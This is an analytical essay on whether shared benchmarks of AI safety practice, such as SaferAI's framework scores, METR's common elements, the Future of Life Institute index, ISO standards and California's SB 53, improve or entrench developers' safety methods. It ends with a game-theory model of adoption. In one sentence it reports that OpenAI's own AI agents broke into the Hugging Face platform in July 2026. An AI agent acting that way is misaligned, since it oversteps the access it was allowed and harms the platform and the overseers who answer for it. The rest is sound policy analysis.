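# Do shared benchmarks of good practice improve AI safety methods or entrench them?

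## What is a benchmark of safety practice, and what would it mean for one to improve or entrench a method?

A benchmark of safety practice is a shared statement of what good safety work involves, used to compare, score or certify organisations. Aviation, nuclear power and banking have long had such benchmarks. In artificial intelligence they are only a few years old and apply mainly to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. A benchmark might list the topics that a developer's safety policy should cover, or the tests that a developer should run before releasing a model. Each item on the list is called a criterion.

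Shared lists like these can spread a good method to companies that would not have found it, or paid for it, on their own. They can also keep a mediocre method in use, because companies earn credit for that method and none for a better one. Both could happen at once, in different companies or on different criteria, so the terms of the question need to be defined before evidence can help answer it.

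In AI research, "benchmark" usually means a set of test tasks that scores a model. A current example is the Safety Index, which the model-comparison company Artificial Analysis launched in December 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index combines five evaluations and covers both harmful requests and harmless ones of the same type. The score goes up when a model refuses the harmful requests and answers the harmless ones, so a model can't come top by refusing everything. A benchmark of safety practice covers things that such a score does not measure, such as whether the developer checked the model for weapons knowledge before release, who in the company could have stopped that release, and how well the company protects the model from thieves.

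When a benchmark of practice gives credit for running a particular kind of model test, the credit is worth only as much as the test. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argued in November 2026 that refusal rates and single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves in real use, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

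### What a safety framework contains

Most outside comparisons of frontier developers start from their safety frameworks. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it identifies, assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) divides what such a document should contain into four parts: how the developer looks for risks, how much risk it will accept and how it measures that, what safeguards it will use, and who makes the decisions and who checks them.

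Most frameworks center on an if-then rule. The developer names a capability threshold, meaning a level of dangerous ability, and commits in advance to stronger safeguards for any model that reaches it. In a simple version of this rule, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys a model with "High" capability in a field it tracks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reproduces the threshold for biology and chemistry, where a model counts as High if it can give people with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat.

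In practice the rule works in stages. The developer runs dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model can do something seriously harmful, such as help make a weapon. The testers try to draw out the model's full ability, because a weak test would make a dangerous model look safe. They then compare the result with the threshold. If the model has crossed it, the developer adds safeguards, such as filters on what users can ask and receive, monitoring of use, and tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy). The next step is to judge whether those safeguards are good enough. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large developers, distinguishes two thresholds, one for the model's ability and one for the risk that remains after the safeguards are in place. Many frameworks also contain a pause commitment,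 a promise to stop development or deployment if the required safeguards are not ready.

Judging the remaining risk requires a baseline, and developers use different ones. Some use a fixed date in the past. Others have a marginal-risk clause, which lets them judge a model by how much risk it adds to what competitors have already released. The Forum sees drawbacks in both approaches. A fixed baseline could put a careful developer at a disadvantage when others proceed with weaker safeguards, while a moving one may let the accepted level of risk gradually rise.

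METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first that September. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) records that the government encouraged other companies to publish their safety policies before the summit it hosted on 1 and 2 November of that year. Companies made a firmer promise at the next summit, in Seoul, where sixteen of them agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. Each would publish a safety framework before a further summit in France in early 2025. The text, available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also commits the signatories, without legal force, to set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below those thresholds.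 Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government.

Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI signed in February 2025 (MLex, 2025), bringing the number of signatories to twenty. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six of the other eight signatories had published no framework, and IBM and Samsung had issued documents of a different kind.

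The Seoul promise's role in this is less certain than the sequence of events suggests. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) note in *International AI Safety Report* that more than half of the twelve frameworks appeared in 2025, the year of the deadline. The Abu Dhabi technology group G42 explicitly tied its framework to the commitments, but Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023. Frameworks also change often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4 in 2026, so any comparison between companies holds only for the versions current on a given day.

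### Four kinds of benchmark

Benchmarks of practice differ in who writes them and in what happens to an organisation that falls short.

One kind of benchmark describes existing practice. Researchers or industry bodies read the published frameworks and set out what they have in common. METR's *Common Elements* is the main example. It lists nine elements, including capability thresholds, security for model weights and conditions for halting development, and records which policies contain each. A company cannot fail this kind of benchmark. At worst, a table shows that its policy lacks an element. METR also says that listing a document does not mean endorsing it.

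In a **scorecard**, an outside group decides what good practice would be and marks each company by its distance from that ideal. The research organisation SaferAI, where Stelling and colleagues work, took its criteria from risk management in older high-risk industries. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives companies letter grades from a panel of experts. A poor mark carries no penalty beyond reputation, though reputation can matter to recruits, investors and regulators. Scorers sometimes work with the companies they score. In an announcement carried by Zawya, *G42 publishes its Frontier AI Safety Framework*, G42 credits both METR and SaferAI with helping to shape its framework.

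Committees of experts, many from the industry concerned, write **certifiable standards** through bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. One example is ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI within an organisation. To certify a company, an auditor inspects its work and records. A company that fails gets no certificate, or loses the one it has, and so loses any customers who insist on certification.

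**Legal requirements** come from legislators and regulators, and a company can face a penalty for ignoring them. Under California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, large frontier developers must publish a framework, and violations can cost up to $1 million each, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI falls between a standard and a law. Signing it is voluntary, but gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act.

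A criterion can pass from one kind to another. A few companies first adopted capability thresholds voluntarily. In August 2024, METR reported that every policy it had studied used them. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use, and signatories of the EU Code must define tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The California law came less than two and a half years after the first company policy.

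### Methods, processes and outcomes

Any of these benchmarks can prescribe a method, a management process or an outcome, and this choice matters a good deal for what the benchmark might entrench. To prevent the theft of model weights, for example, a method requirement could oblige the developer to encrypt the weights and keep them on machines with no internet connection. A process requirement would oblige the developer to manage the risk systematically, perhaps by making one executive responsible and reviewing the risk every year, but would let it choose the technique. An outcome requirement would set a limit on the chance that a criminal group steals the weights and let the developer decide how to meet it.

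The Seoul commitments cover methods, processes and outcomes. Signatories promise to use a specific method, red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack a model to find its weaknesses. They also commit to a process by promising to set out explicit procedures for when a model exceeds a threshold. Their promise to withhold a model whose risks stay above the threshold concerns an outcome, although a company that chooses its own threshold also chooses how demanding that outcome is.

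Outcome requirements leave room for methods that nobody has invented yet. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) suggest that one might require that the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a stated amount of damage not rise by more than a stated number of percentage points. They consider such risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds. But somebody has to estimate the likelihood. Nuclear engineers can often use historical failure rates of components, whereas estimates of frontier AI risk are mostly qualitative, as the Frontier Model Forum points out.

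Capability thresholds avoid part of that difficulty, because a developer can test whether a model is able to do something and then infer how dangerous the ability would be. A capability threshold is one method of managing risk, although this inference makes it look like a limit on risk, so a benchmark that requires one prescribes a method. Under the Seoul text, companies may define thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model. Signatories of the EU Code must define their tiers in terms of capabilities, but may add other measures.

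Drafters can soften a method requirement with an equivalence clause, which accepts a different method if the developer shows that it works at least as well as the named one. In a related provision, signatories of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) recognise that they will often need "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. "State of the art" names no technique, so the requirement can change as techniques improve, provided someone keeps track of the state of the art.

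A method requirement can entrench a technique directly. A process requirement lets a developer adopt a better technique or keep a poor one. An outcome requirement is most likely to entrench the way the outcome is measured, because everyone must agree on the measure before anyone can judge who has met the requirement.

### What would count as improving or entrenching

Suppose that four developers test their models for knowledge of biological weapons. One spends four weeks on it with outside biologists, and another spends two. The other two consult no experts and give their models a multiple-choice quiz. A benchmark then appears that awards full marks for two weeks of expert testing. The benchmark might have one or more of four effects.

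- The two developers with the quiz bring in experts for two weeks. The benchmark has raised the worst performers.
- The most careful developer, wanting to stay visibly ahead, improves its four-week test. The benchmark has raised the best.
- Some years later all four still run the two-week test, although researchers have found a method that detects more. The benchmark has held everyone at a fixed method.
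- The most careful developer cuts its testing to two weeks, because the extra time earns no marks. The benchmark has pulled the best down.

If the developers that gave quizzes test more and the leader tests less, average expert testing rises from one and a half weeks to two, but the most thorough programme in the industry shrinks by half. The average would show only the improvement. Whether the trade is a good one depends on whether the greater danger comes from the least careful developer or from the one with the most capable models.

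A method is entrenched when it stays in use because the benchmark names it, even though a better one is available or could be developed. Companies also keep old methods because they are cheap or because nobody has shown them anything better, but neither counts as entrenchment. Entrenchment is hardest to observe when nobody developed the better method because no one would have received credit for it. Lock-in is a stronger condition, in which no single organisation can profitably abandon the old method because the others still use it. For instance, a developer with a better test might find that regulators and customers can interpret only the results of the familiar one.

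A benchmark's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, so comparing practice before and after will often mislead. OpenAI tightened its safeguards considerably in the second half of 2026. It introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments with evidence that a system is acceptably safe, and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. A scorecard from that autumn might well record an improvement. But OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) dates the stronger safeguards from an incident in July, when the company's own AI agents broke into the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. A benchmark may therefore not have caused the improvement. A before-and-after comparison can also miss a benefit. If competition would have weakened safety practices, a benchmark that kept them level did some good, even though the scores would not change.

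A rise in scores also does not guarantee a rise in safety. The score has to reflect the published text, the text has to reflect what staff do, and what they do has to reduce the risk. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that documented commitments may not match practice, and that their study assesses whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. When an organisation meets the benchmark on paper without changing its work, this is usually called decoupling. Bengio and colleagues cite an OECD analysis of twenty organisations that report on their AI risk management under a G7 scheme. Few of them systematically checked whether their documented controls corresponded to real-world outcomes. Most developers may therefore not have measured whether their practices reduce the risk.

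## How are developers' published safety frameworks compared against a common standard?

The most detailed comparison of safety frameworks comes from SaferAI, where Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria. In the March 2026 version of their study, no company scores more than 34%. The researchers also calculate how high a company could score if it copied the best of its competitors' existing commitments. Copying is the most direct way for a shared benchmark to improve weak policies, so this potential score gives an idea of how much a benchmark could achieve without new methods.

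### How SaferAI scores a framework

The study's criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation (how much risk is acceptable, and how to measure it), risk treatment (the safeguards) and risk governance. These match the four parts of a framework outlined earlier.

Within a dimension, some criteria count for much more than others. Publishing risk models, which trace step by step how an AI model's abilities could lead to harm, counts for 4% of the total score, while having an executive in charge of risk counts for less than 1%. These weights are judgements about what matters most for managing risk.

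The team graded twelve companies on 65 criteria, for a total of 780 grades, using a seven-step scale. A company gets 0% if its framework does not mention the subject, 10% for a bare mention, 25% for partial treatment, 50% for moderate treatment with important gaps, 75% for substantial detail, 90% for excellent treatment, and 100% for the highest possible standard. The steps are smaller at the bottom to separate subjects that a company ignores from those it barely mentions.

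Anthropic received 100% on the criterion for how often a company tests its models, the only perfect mark in the study. Its policy ties new tests to both a fixed time interval and an increase in computing power. Naver got 90% for promising to test every three months, or when performance rises sixfold. Seven companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, got 10% or less.

Wording also affects the mark. A company that writes "we will" scores higher than one that writes "we may consider". The authors argue that a framework should settle the response to a risk before it arises, so that staff, regulators and the public can examine the response in advance. They accept that an independent audit can hold a company to account without firm public promises, and on some criteria they give credit for outside verification instead. On the security of model weights, for example, a strong third-party check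 can earn the marks otherwise given for describing the security measures and proving that they suffice. This works like an equivalence clause, since a company can earn the same mark in a different way.

One researcher scored the first three dimensions and a second scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the marks for consistency between companies, and the team went over them until few disagreements remained. The team published more than 100,000 words of reasons and suggestions on little more than 100 pages of company policy, along with the passages it relied on. Readers who dispute a mark can therefore check the reasoning and passages behind it. But because the scorers settled their differences before publishing, readers can't tell from the marks how closely an independent team would have agreed.

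SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, drew on everything a company had published, including research papers and the reports that accompany new models. For this study the team read only the frameworks, because a framework is a standing commitment, while a research paper may describe something a company tried once, and because large companies publish far more papers than small ones. The drawback is that companies get no credit for practices they describe only elsewhere. In a 2022 paper, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for dangers that nobody has listed in advance. Its framework does not commit the company to this, so Anthropic scored 0% for identifying unknown risks.

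Anthropic's marks are also for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025. Version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is dated 24 February 2026, after scoring had closed, and drops the company's promise to pause on its own. The pause criterion is worth a little over 3% of the total, and version 2.2 earned half marks on it. Losing those marks would lower Anthropic's score by about 1.5 points, more than its one-point lead over OpenAI. Version 3.0 also has a section on external review, which might earn marks elsewhere, so the new total could be higher or lower. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026. The figures below predate that update.

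### The scores and the peer ceiling

Anthropic (34%) and OpenAI (33%) score highest, followed by G42 (24%), Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%). Microsoft and Amazon each score 18%, xAI and Nvidia 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The median is 18%, and no company reaches 50% in any of the four dimensions.

These totals are low partly because the criteria are demanding, and Stelling and colleagues call them aspirational. They wanted to know how far AI companies are from what people would expect in aviation or nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. They say that low scores may be natural in a field this young.

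Different companies score highest on different criteria. Cohere, last overall, scores highest for explaining which risks it prioritizes. Amazon spends nearly three pages on its security and scores highest for protecting model weights, where xAI scores 0%. But xAI's five-step description of how someone might use AI to develop a biological or chemical weapon is the assessment's leading example of a published risk model. Nvidia scores highest for risk culture, with regular safety drills and interviews in which engineers can report early signs of trouble.

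The peer ceiling is the score a company would get if it matched the highest mark any company received on each criterion, using the usual weights. Suppose there are only two criteria, equally weighted. Company A scores 80% and 10%, which makes 45% overall. Company B scores 20% and 60%, which makes 40%. The peer ceiling combines A's 80% on the first criterion with B's 60% on the second, which makes 70%, far above either company's total.

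The ceiling depends on whether the companies are good at different things. If B had scored 60% on the first criterion and 20% on the second, its total would still be 40%, but the ceiling would be only 50%, because A would have little to learn from B.

SaferAI's mark for auditing gives equal weight to internal and external audits. Microsoft has the highest mark for internal audits (50%) but only 10% for external ones, while G42 has the highest mark for external audits (90%) but only 25% for internal ones. G42's average of 57.5% is the best in the industry, but a company that combined G42's external audits with Microsoft's internal ones would reach 70%.

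A framework that matched the best developer's score on each of the 65 criteria would score 54% overall. That is three times the median and 20 points above Anthropic, the top scorer, so even the leader could improve considerably by adopting its competitors' practices. In SaferAI's figures, the gap varies between dimensions.

| Dimension | Median | Best company | Peer ceiling | Gap between median and ceiling |
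|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% | 55 points |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% | 33 points |
| Risk identification | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% | 31 points |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% | 22 points |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% | 36 points |

Stelling and colleagues suggest that low scores in governance and in risk analysis have different causes. Banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long had board risk committees, risk officers and internal auditors, and a few AI companies have introduced something similar. OpenAI and Naver describe strong board oversight, Anthropic has a senior executive responsible for its policy, and G42 has a management committee for AI risk. Good governance practices therefore exist, but most AI companies have not adopted them.

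According to the paper, the methods needed for risk analysis may not exist yet. No company states how likely a severe harm must be for the risk to be unacceptable. OpenAI, for instance, counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but gives no probability. Nor does any company set a limit on how often attackers may get past its safeguards.

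If this is right, a benchmark built from current practice could do a lot for governance, where the typical company is far behind the best. In risk analysis, though, a company could fully satisfy such a benchmark and still meet only 39% of SaferAI's standard. Companies would then all have full marks for methods that fall well short of what older industries expect, and little reason to look for better ones.

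The individual scores only partly support this explanation. On some criteria, every company scored very low even though no technical obstacle prevents a higher score. SaferAI gives credit for consulting the public or regulators about how much risk is acceptable, which requires no new science, yet Google DeepMind scored 10% and every other company scored 0%. All twelve companies scored 0% for promising not to interfere with the findings of outside evaluators, though any of them could add that promise to its framework in a sentence. No company scored above 10% for seeking out unknown risks, although SaferAI notes that researchers have already described methods for doing so. In these cases, the likelier explanation is that companies do not want to commit themselves.

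The peer ceiling is probably a little too high. Scorers who are unsure between two marks will sometimes be too generous and sometimes too harsh. These errors tend to cancel out in a company's total, but the ceiling uses only the highest of twelve marks on each criterion, so it includes more of the generous errors.

Some of the highest marks may also go to promises that are easy to make. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score belongs to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues regard as leading in model capabilities (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). The leaders could perhaps learn from these companies. Stelling and colleagues also note that companies away from the frontier may promise more because they face less pressure to act on what they write. They add that a practice that works at one company may not work at another. No company has yet tried to run all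 the best practices together.

### Other yardsticks

METR's list of common elements compares frameworks without scoring them, leaving the judgement to the reader. One element is the timing and frequency of tests, on which SaferAI's marks range from 0% to 100%. METR's approach avoids disputes about whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%, but it does not show whether a common practice is a good one. A company that wanted to do no more than its competitors could also use the list to decide what is enough.

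METR also warns that the frameworks have different purposes. Nvidia's and Cohere's emphasise risks in particular fields of use and do not focus solely on catastrophes. Cohere's 8% score may therefore partly reflect a disagreement about which risks matter, as well as its document's lack of detail. Cohere says it leaves out radiological and nuclear risks, and the risk of AI systems copying themselves, because it considers the research on them immature. SaferAI expects a framework to cover the main risks in the literature or to justify each omission with strong evidence.

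Government guidance can also serve as the standard. Before the UK's 2023 summit, 15 researchers scored companies' statements against the 42 practices in the government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. They reported for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence that no company met more than 82% of the practices. They published their spreadsheet so that readers could change the marks and see the effect on each company's total. Like SaferAI, they hoped that comparing companies would encourage them to improve.

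The 82% in 2023 and the 34% in SaferAI's study are based on different documents and questions, so they don't show a decline. But the contrast shows how much a score depends on the standard used. The best developer seems nearly finished when measured against a list that companies already largely follow, but hardly started when measured against aviation. A company has more reason to keep working if it scores 34% than if it scores 82%, provided that it accepts the standard as fair.

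*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes grading how well a framework would work, without specifying what it should contain. The rubric has seven criteria, supported by 21 narrower indicators. Two criteria concern effectiveness: whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it, and whether it allows for uncertainty. Three concern adherence: how hard the promises are to keep, how likely the company is to keep them, and whether the staff responsible have the power to do so. The remaining two are transparency and scrutiny by outsiders.

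Each criterion receives a grade from A to F, based on how fully the framework meets it, how much room for improvement remains, and whether the effort is proportionate to the stakes. Because the stakes are part of the grade, the same framework might earn a B for today's models but only a C for more dangerous ones. SaferAI keeps its method fixed over time so that scores remain comparable, and under that method an unchanged framework would keep its grade.

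Alaga and colleagues also decline to tie their main criterion to existing best practice. They say the ideal framework might forbid training any frontier model until someone could formally verify that it was safe. In that case, a company that followed every current recommendation would still fall short. Of the standards discussed here, this one rewards companies least for matching their peers, so it is the least likely to entrench familiar methods.

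However, the rubric gives graders very little guidance. It contains no sample commitments, so a company that gets a D may not know what to change. Alaga and colleagues concede this, and also that the six grades are hard to tell apart and that different graders will probably reach different results. Their published example grades five unnamed sample frameworks, so it does not show how the rubric would work on real companies.

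"A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks" proposes three ways to apply its criteria. External researchers could fill in a survey. A group of experts could grade separately, meet to discuss their reasons and then grade again, which is known as a Delphi study. Or an auditor could do the grading with access to confidential documents and key staff. The choice matters because an outsider with only the published text can say very little about some of the criteria. For instance, an auditor is much better placed to judge whether the staff responsible for safety can really stop a release.

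The Future of Life Institute also relies on expert judgement, but it assesses much more than frameworks. Its staff collect company documents, research papers, test results and news reports, and send each company a questionnaire. Five of the nine companies answered it for the summer 2026 edition. The staff sort this evidence under 37 indicators in six domains, one of which is safety frameworks. Seven experts then review the evidence, and each assigns letter grades in the domains they know.

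The experts apply no fixed weights, so each decides how much to count factors such as a company's capability thresholds and who can halt a release. The institute averages their grades in each domain and then averages the six domains, so frameworks make up a sixth of the final grade. The experts can explain their grades and recommend improvements, but their individual grades stay confidential.

This lets the experts reward a good method that nobody thought to list, which SaferAI's scorers can do only where a criterion allows for it. It also makes the result harder to predict or reconstruct. A company that wants a better mark from SaferAI can read the criteria, find the passage that lost marks and rewrite it. For a better mark from the Future of Life Institute, it has to persuade a panel whose members may disagree about what matters. The institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts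 use their discretion and treating every company consistently. Predictable scoring makes it easier for companies to learn from a benchmark, but also easier to tailor their frameworks to it.

### Do higher scores mean better safety work?

SaferAI's scorers check only whether a commitment is present, so a weak commitment can earn good marks. Stelling and colleagues give the example of a company that scores well for defining its capability thresholds clearly but sets them so high that a dangerous model would reach the public before crossing them. Another company might earn high marks for promising outside audits and then hire auditors with too little expertise or independence.

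A detailed description can also score higher than a demanding goal. Amazon scored highest on the security of model weights after naming particular encryption standards and describing its infrastructure at length. Anthropic described its basic security measures in detail, but for more dangerous models it stated mainly what the security had to achieve, which lowered its score. This scoring is sensible because outsiders can check a named measure more easily than a broad aim. But naming an encryption method ties a company to that method more closely than promising to keep out a certain kind of attacker would.

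Companies also may not keep their promises. xAI's framework committed it to sharing the results of its evaluations, but the company released Grok 4 without the usual report on them. Stelling and colleagues mention this case and accept that public scoring may encourage companies to make strong promises for the sake of their reputation. A company can also do careful work and write little about it. The researchers say that outsiders cannot tell these cases apart without independent audits.

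They reply that a low score is still informative. They chose practices they believe companies ought to document in public, and they argue that a framework with a low score, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. This is a reasonable defence of low scores, but it doesn't help much with high ones, because a company could earn a high score by managing risk carefully or only by writing carefully. The Future of Life Institute looks at a wider range of evidence but has the same difficulty, because it cannot check companies' claims independently and has to assume that their official reports are true. It does not assess how much companies invest in protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it.

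How much this matters depends on what a framework is for. Stelling and colleagues distinguish between a framework that helps a company learn to manage new risks and one that lets outsiders hold the company to its commitments. Flexible language may suit a company that is still learning, because nobody knows yet which safeguards will work, but it is a weakness if a regulator or an investor wants to know what the company will do. They do not say which purpose should come first, but they conclude that current frameworks serve learning better than accountability. A developer could therefore accept its low score as accurate and still argue that its framework is sensible.

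Very different commitments can get the same mark on the seven-step scale. Four companies share the highest mark for pause commitments, 50%. OpenAI promises to halt further development of a model that reaches its most serious threshold, but does not mention withdrawing models already in use. Anthropic's version 2.2 promised to pause the training of more capable models and listed withdrawal as a last resort. Meta promises to stop only if a model would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario, which leaves out models that add little to what existing tools can do. xAI says only that it "may" shut a system down temporarily. Readers who care about pauses would have to read the reasons behind the marks to tell these commitments apart.

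Small differences in total score are not very reliable. Stelling and colleagues give Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, a gap of less than one percentage point before rounding. On the criterion for publishing risk models, Meta received 50% and Google DeepMind 25%. If Google DeepMind had also received 50%, its total would have risen by a full percentage point, enough to overtake Meta. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between a 25% and a 50% is not always sharp.

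A different scorecard, Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch (2025), puts Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta. It tracks what companies do about safety as well as what they promise. According to the SaferAI study, AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% overall and Meta 5%. Google DeepMind scored 26% for planning ahead for dangerous capabilities and 13% for sharing information about risks, while Meta scored 0% on both.

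Stelling and colleagues do not regard this as a contradiction. Meta's framework contains more explicit risk models and more detailed promises to monitor its models after release. Google DeepMind's framework leaves more to the company's discretion, using phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Other scorecards give credit for safety research and for the reports that accompany new models, both of which SaferAI deliberately leaves out. On this view, the scorecards complement each other. This is reasonable, but customers and legislators still cannot use either ranking to judge which of the two companies is safer. A ranking of frameworks compares documents, and companies that do more safety work do not always write stronger ones.

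In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman writes that he does not "feel great about" his scorecard's numbers and sees the site mainly as a collection of information. When a reader asked why the site displayed so many numbers, the answer was that they were much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute. This is probably true, but people who see a percentage in a news story or policy paper will not usually see his doubts about it.

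The scorers' independence is open to question because SaferAI helped G42 write its framework and then placed it third, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasons for every mark, so readers can look for favouritism. Even a fair scorer would probably have rated G42 highly, however, because people who know a standard's requirements can help a company write a document that meets them. G42 is the only one of the twelve with a formal management risk committee, and it promises annual external audits. It would get the same score whether those arrangements work, which would make this a small example of a benchmark improving a company's practice, or exist mainly on paper, which would mean the company had learned to write for the test.

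The peer ceiling does not depend much on G42. Excluding G42 would lower the best marks for a management committee, external audits and security thresholds, and would reduce the overall ceiling from 54% to about 52%. The finding that companies could learn a great deal from one another would still hold.

The scorecards also draw on each other. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's four dimensions as its indicators for frameworks, and SaferAI supplied evidence for the grading. The institute's own panel does all the grading, so its results can differ from SaferAI's. In summer 2026 the panel gave Google DeepMind a C for its framework and Meta a C-minus, whereas SaferAI had ranked Meta higher, although both companies had updated their frameworks in the meantime. The institute also draws partly on AI Lab Watch to assess technical safety research.

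Borrowing criteria saves work and makes the results easier to compare, but it also makes agreement between the panel and SaferAI weaker evidence than if each had developed its own. Both ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second. They may be right, but they were looking for the same things, and the panel could easily miss a safeguard that SaferAI's criteria omit.

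## How could a shared benchmark raise the quality of safety work, and has it done so in other industries?

A typical AI developer could triple its SaferAI score by copying commitments that its competitors have already made. A shared benchmark could encourage this copying by drawing attention to a practice that one company has shown to be feasible, putting companies' reputations at stake, turning a leader's method into written instructions, and giving organisations a common measure for comparing their results. Medicine, workplace safety and the chemical industry have used such benchmarks for much longer than AI has. Researchers in those fields have been able to count deaths, injuries and emissions, whereas AI scorecards mostly measure commitments.

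### Four ways to improve practice

Companies that resist a safety practice often argue that it costs too much or takes too long. That is harder to argue once a competitor follows the practice and stays in business. For example, if G42 carries out the annual external audits it has promised, a larger developer can hardly claim that no AI company could accept them. The promise alone is weaker evidence, since difficulties may appear only once the audits begin. A benchmark helps by drawing the attention of regulators, customers and the larger company's own staff to such examples.

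Public comparison also affects reputation. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe how comparison can work even in private. When a trade association shows a room of chief executives how far one company lags behind, it embarrasses that company's chief executive and shows the leading companies which company to pressure. They have a reason to do so because the public often blames a whole industry for one company's accident.

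But a shared reputation can also protect the worst performers. King and Lenox compare some industry codes to a smoke screen, because outsiders find it harder to tell careful companies from careless ones when every company can point to the same code. A list of companies that have signed the same commitments has this problem, which a scorecard avoids by grading each company separately.

A written standard can help companies adopt methods that other companies developed. O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung, who argue for technical standards in AI safety, point out that new practices are often vague and differ from company to company. Experts who write a standard have to agree on a precise version. Other companies can then follow it with less trial and error, and may be able to hire people who have already applied it elsewhere. Legislators can also refer to the standard instead of judging technical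 methods themselves.

Cihon, who made an early case for AI standards in 2019, accepted in a reply to O'Keefe and colleagues that it is difficult for standards to "influence the vanguard". The best methods usually start with the leading companies, so a standard based on those methods raises the minimum, but the leaders learn little from it. This matters in AI because the leading companies also build the most capable models, which may be the most dangerous.

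SaferAI's figures make the limit look less severe, because they show that no developer leads on everything. A company can be ahead of most others on model testing but behind them on internal audits. Cihon's point still fully applies, though, to methods that no company has yet.

Companies that lag behind may also be unable to apply what they read. King and Lenox cite Nash and Howard, who studied 16 chemical plants and found that an industry code most influenced companies that already had some environmental programme. Information also flowed more easily among the more advanced companies. A developer with no biosecurity staff, for instance, would struggle to follow even a clear standard for testing biological risks.

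Shared measures let organisations learn from each other's results. Suppose two developers each report that their safeguards stop 95% of attacks. One counts single prompts from ordinary users, and the other counts week-long attempts by professionals. Neither can tell whose safeguards are better. If both used the same test and one scored much worse, its engineers would know that a better method existed and whom to ask.

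### When does making adoption visible help?

Adopting a competitor's safeguard takes time and money, and a developer may hold back because it doubts that others will do the same. A simple game shows when a benchmark could overcome this reluctance. Two developers each decide whether to adopt a safeguard, such as a month of outside testing before every release. The table gives the payoffs for one developer, and the other faces the same payoffs. Higher numbers are better, and all of them are invented for illustration.

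| This developer's choice | The other adopts | The other does not adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt | 4 | 0 |
| Do not adopt | 3 | 2 |

If both adopt, each gets 4, perhaps because customers trust the whole industry more. If neither does, each gets 2. A lone adopter pays for the testing, loses sales to its faster competitor and gets 0, while the competitor gets 3. So each developer does better by adopting if the other adopts (4 rather than 3) and by holding back if the other holds back (2 rather than 0).

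Let *p* be the probability that one developer assigns to the other adopting. Adopting is then worth 4*p* on average, and holding back is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Adopting is therefore the better choice when *p* is above two thirds. A developer that thinks its competitor is as likely as not to adopt would expect 2 from adopting and 2.5 from holding back. Two developers with the same doubts could therefore both hold back, even though both would prefer that both adopt. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

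A benchmark can help here without rewarding or punishing anyone if it makes adoption visible. One developer can then safely adopt first, because the other will see this and prefer a payoff of 4 to a payoff of 3. But the information has to be credible. A published promise that nobody checks may not persuade a competitor that the probability of adoption is above two thirds.

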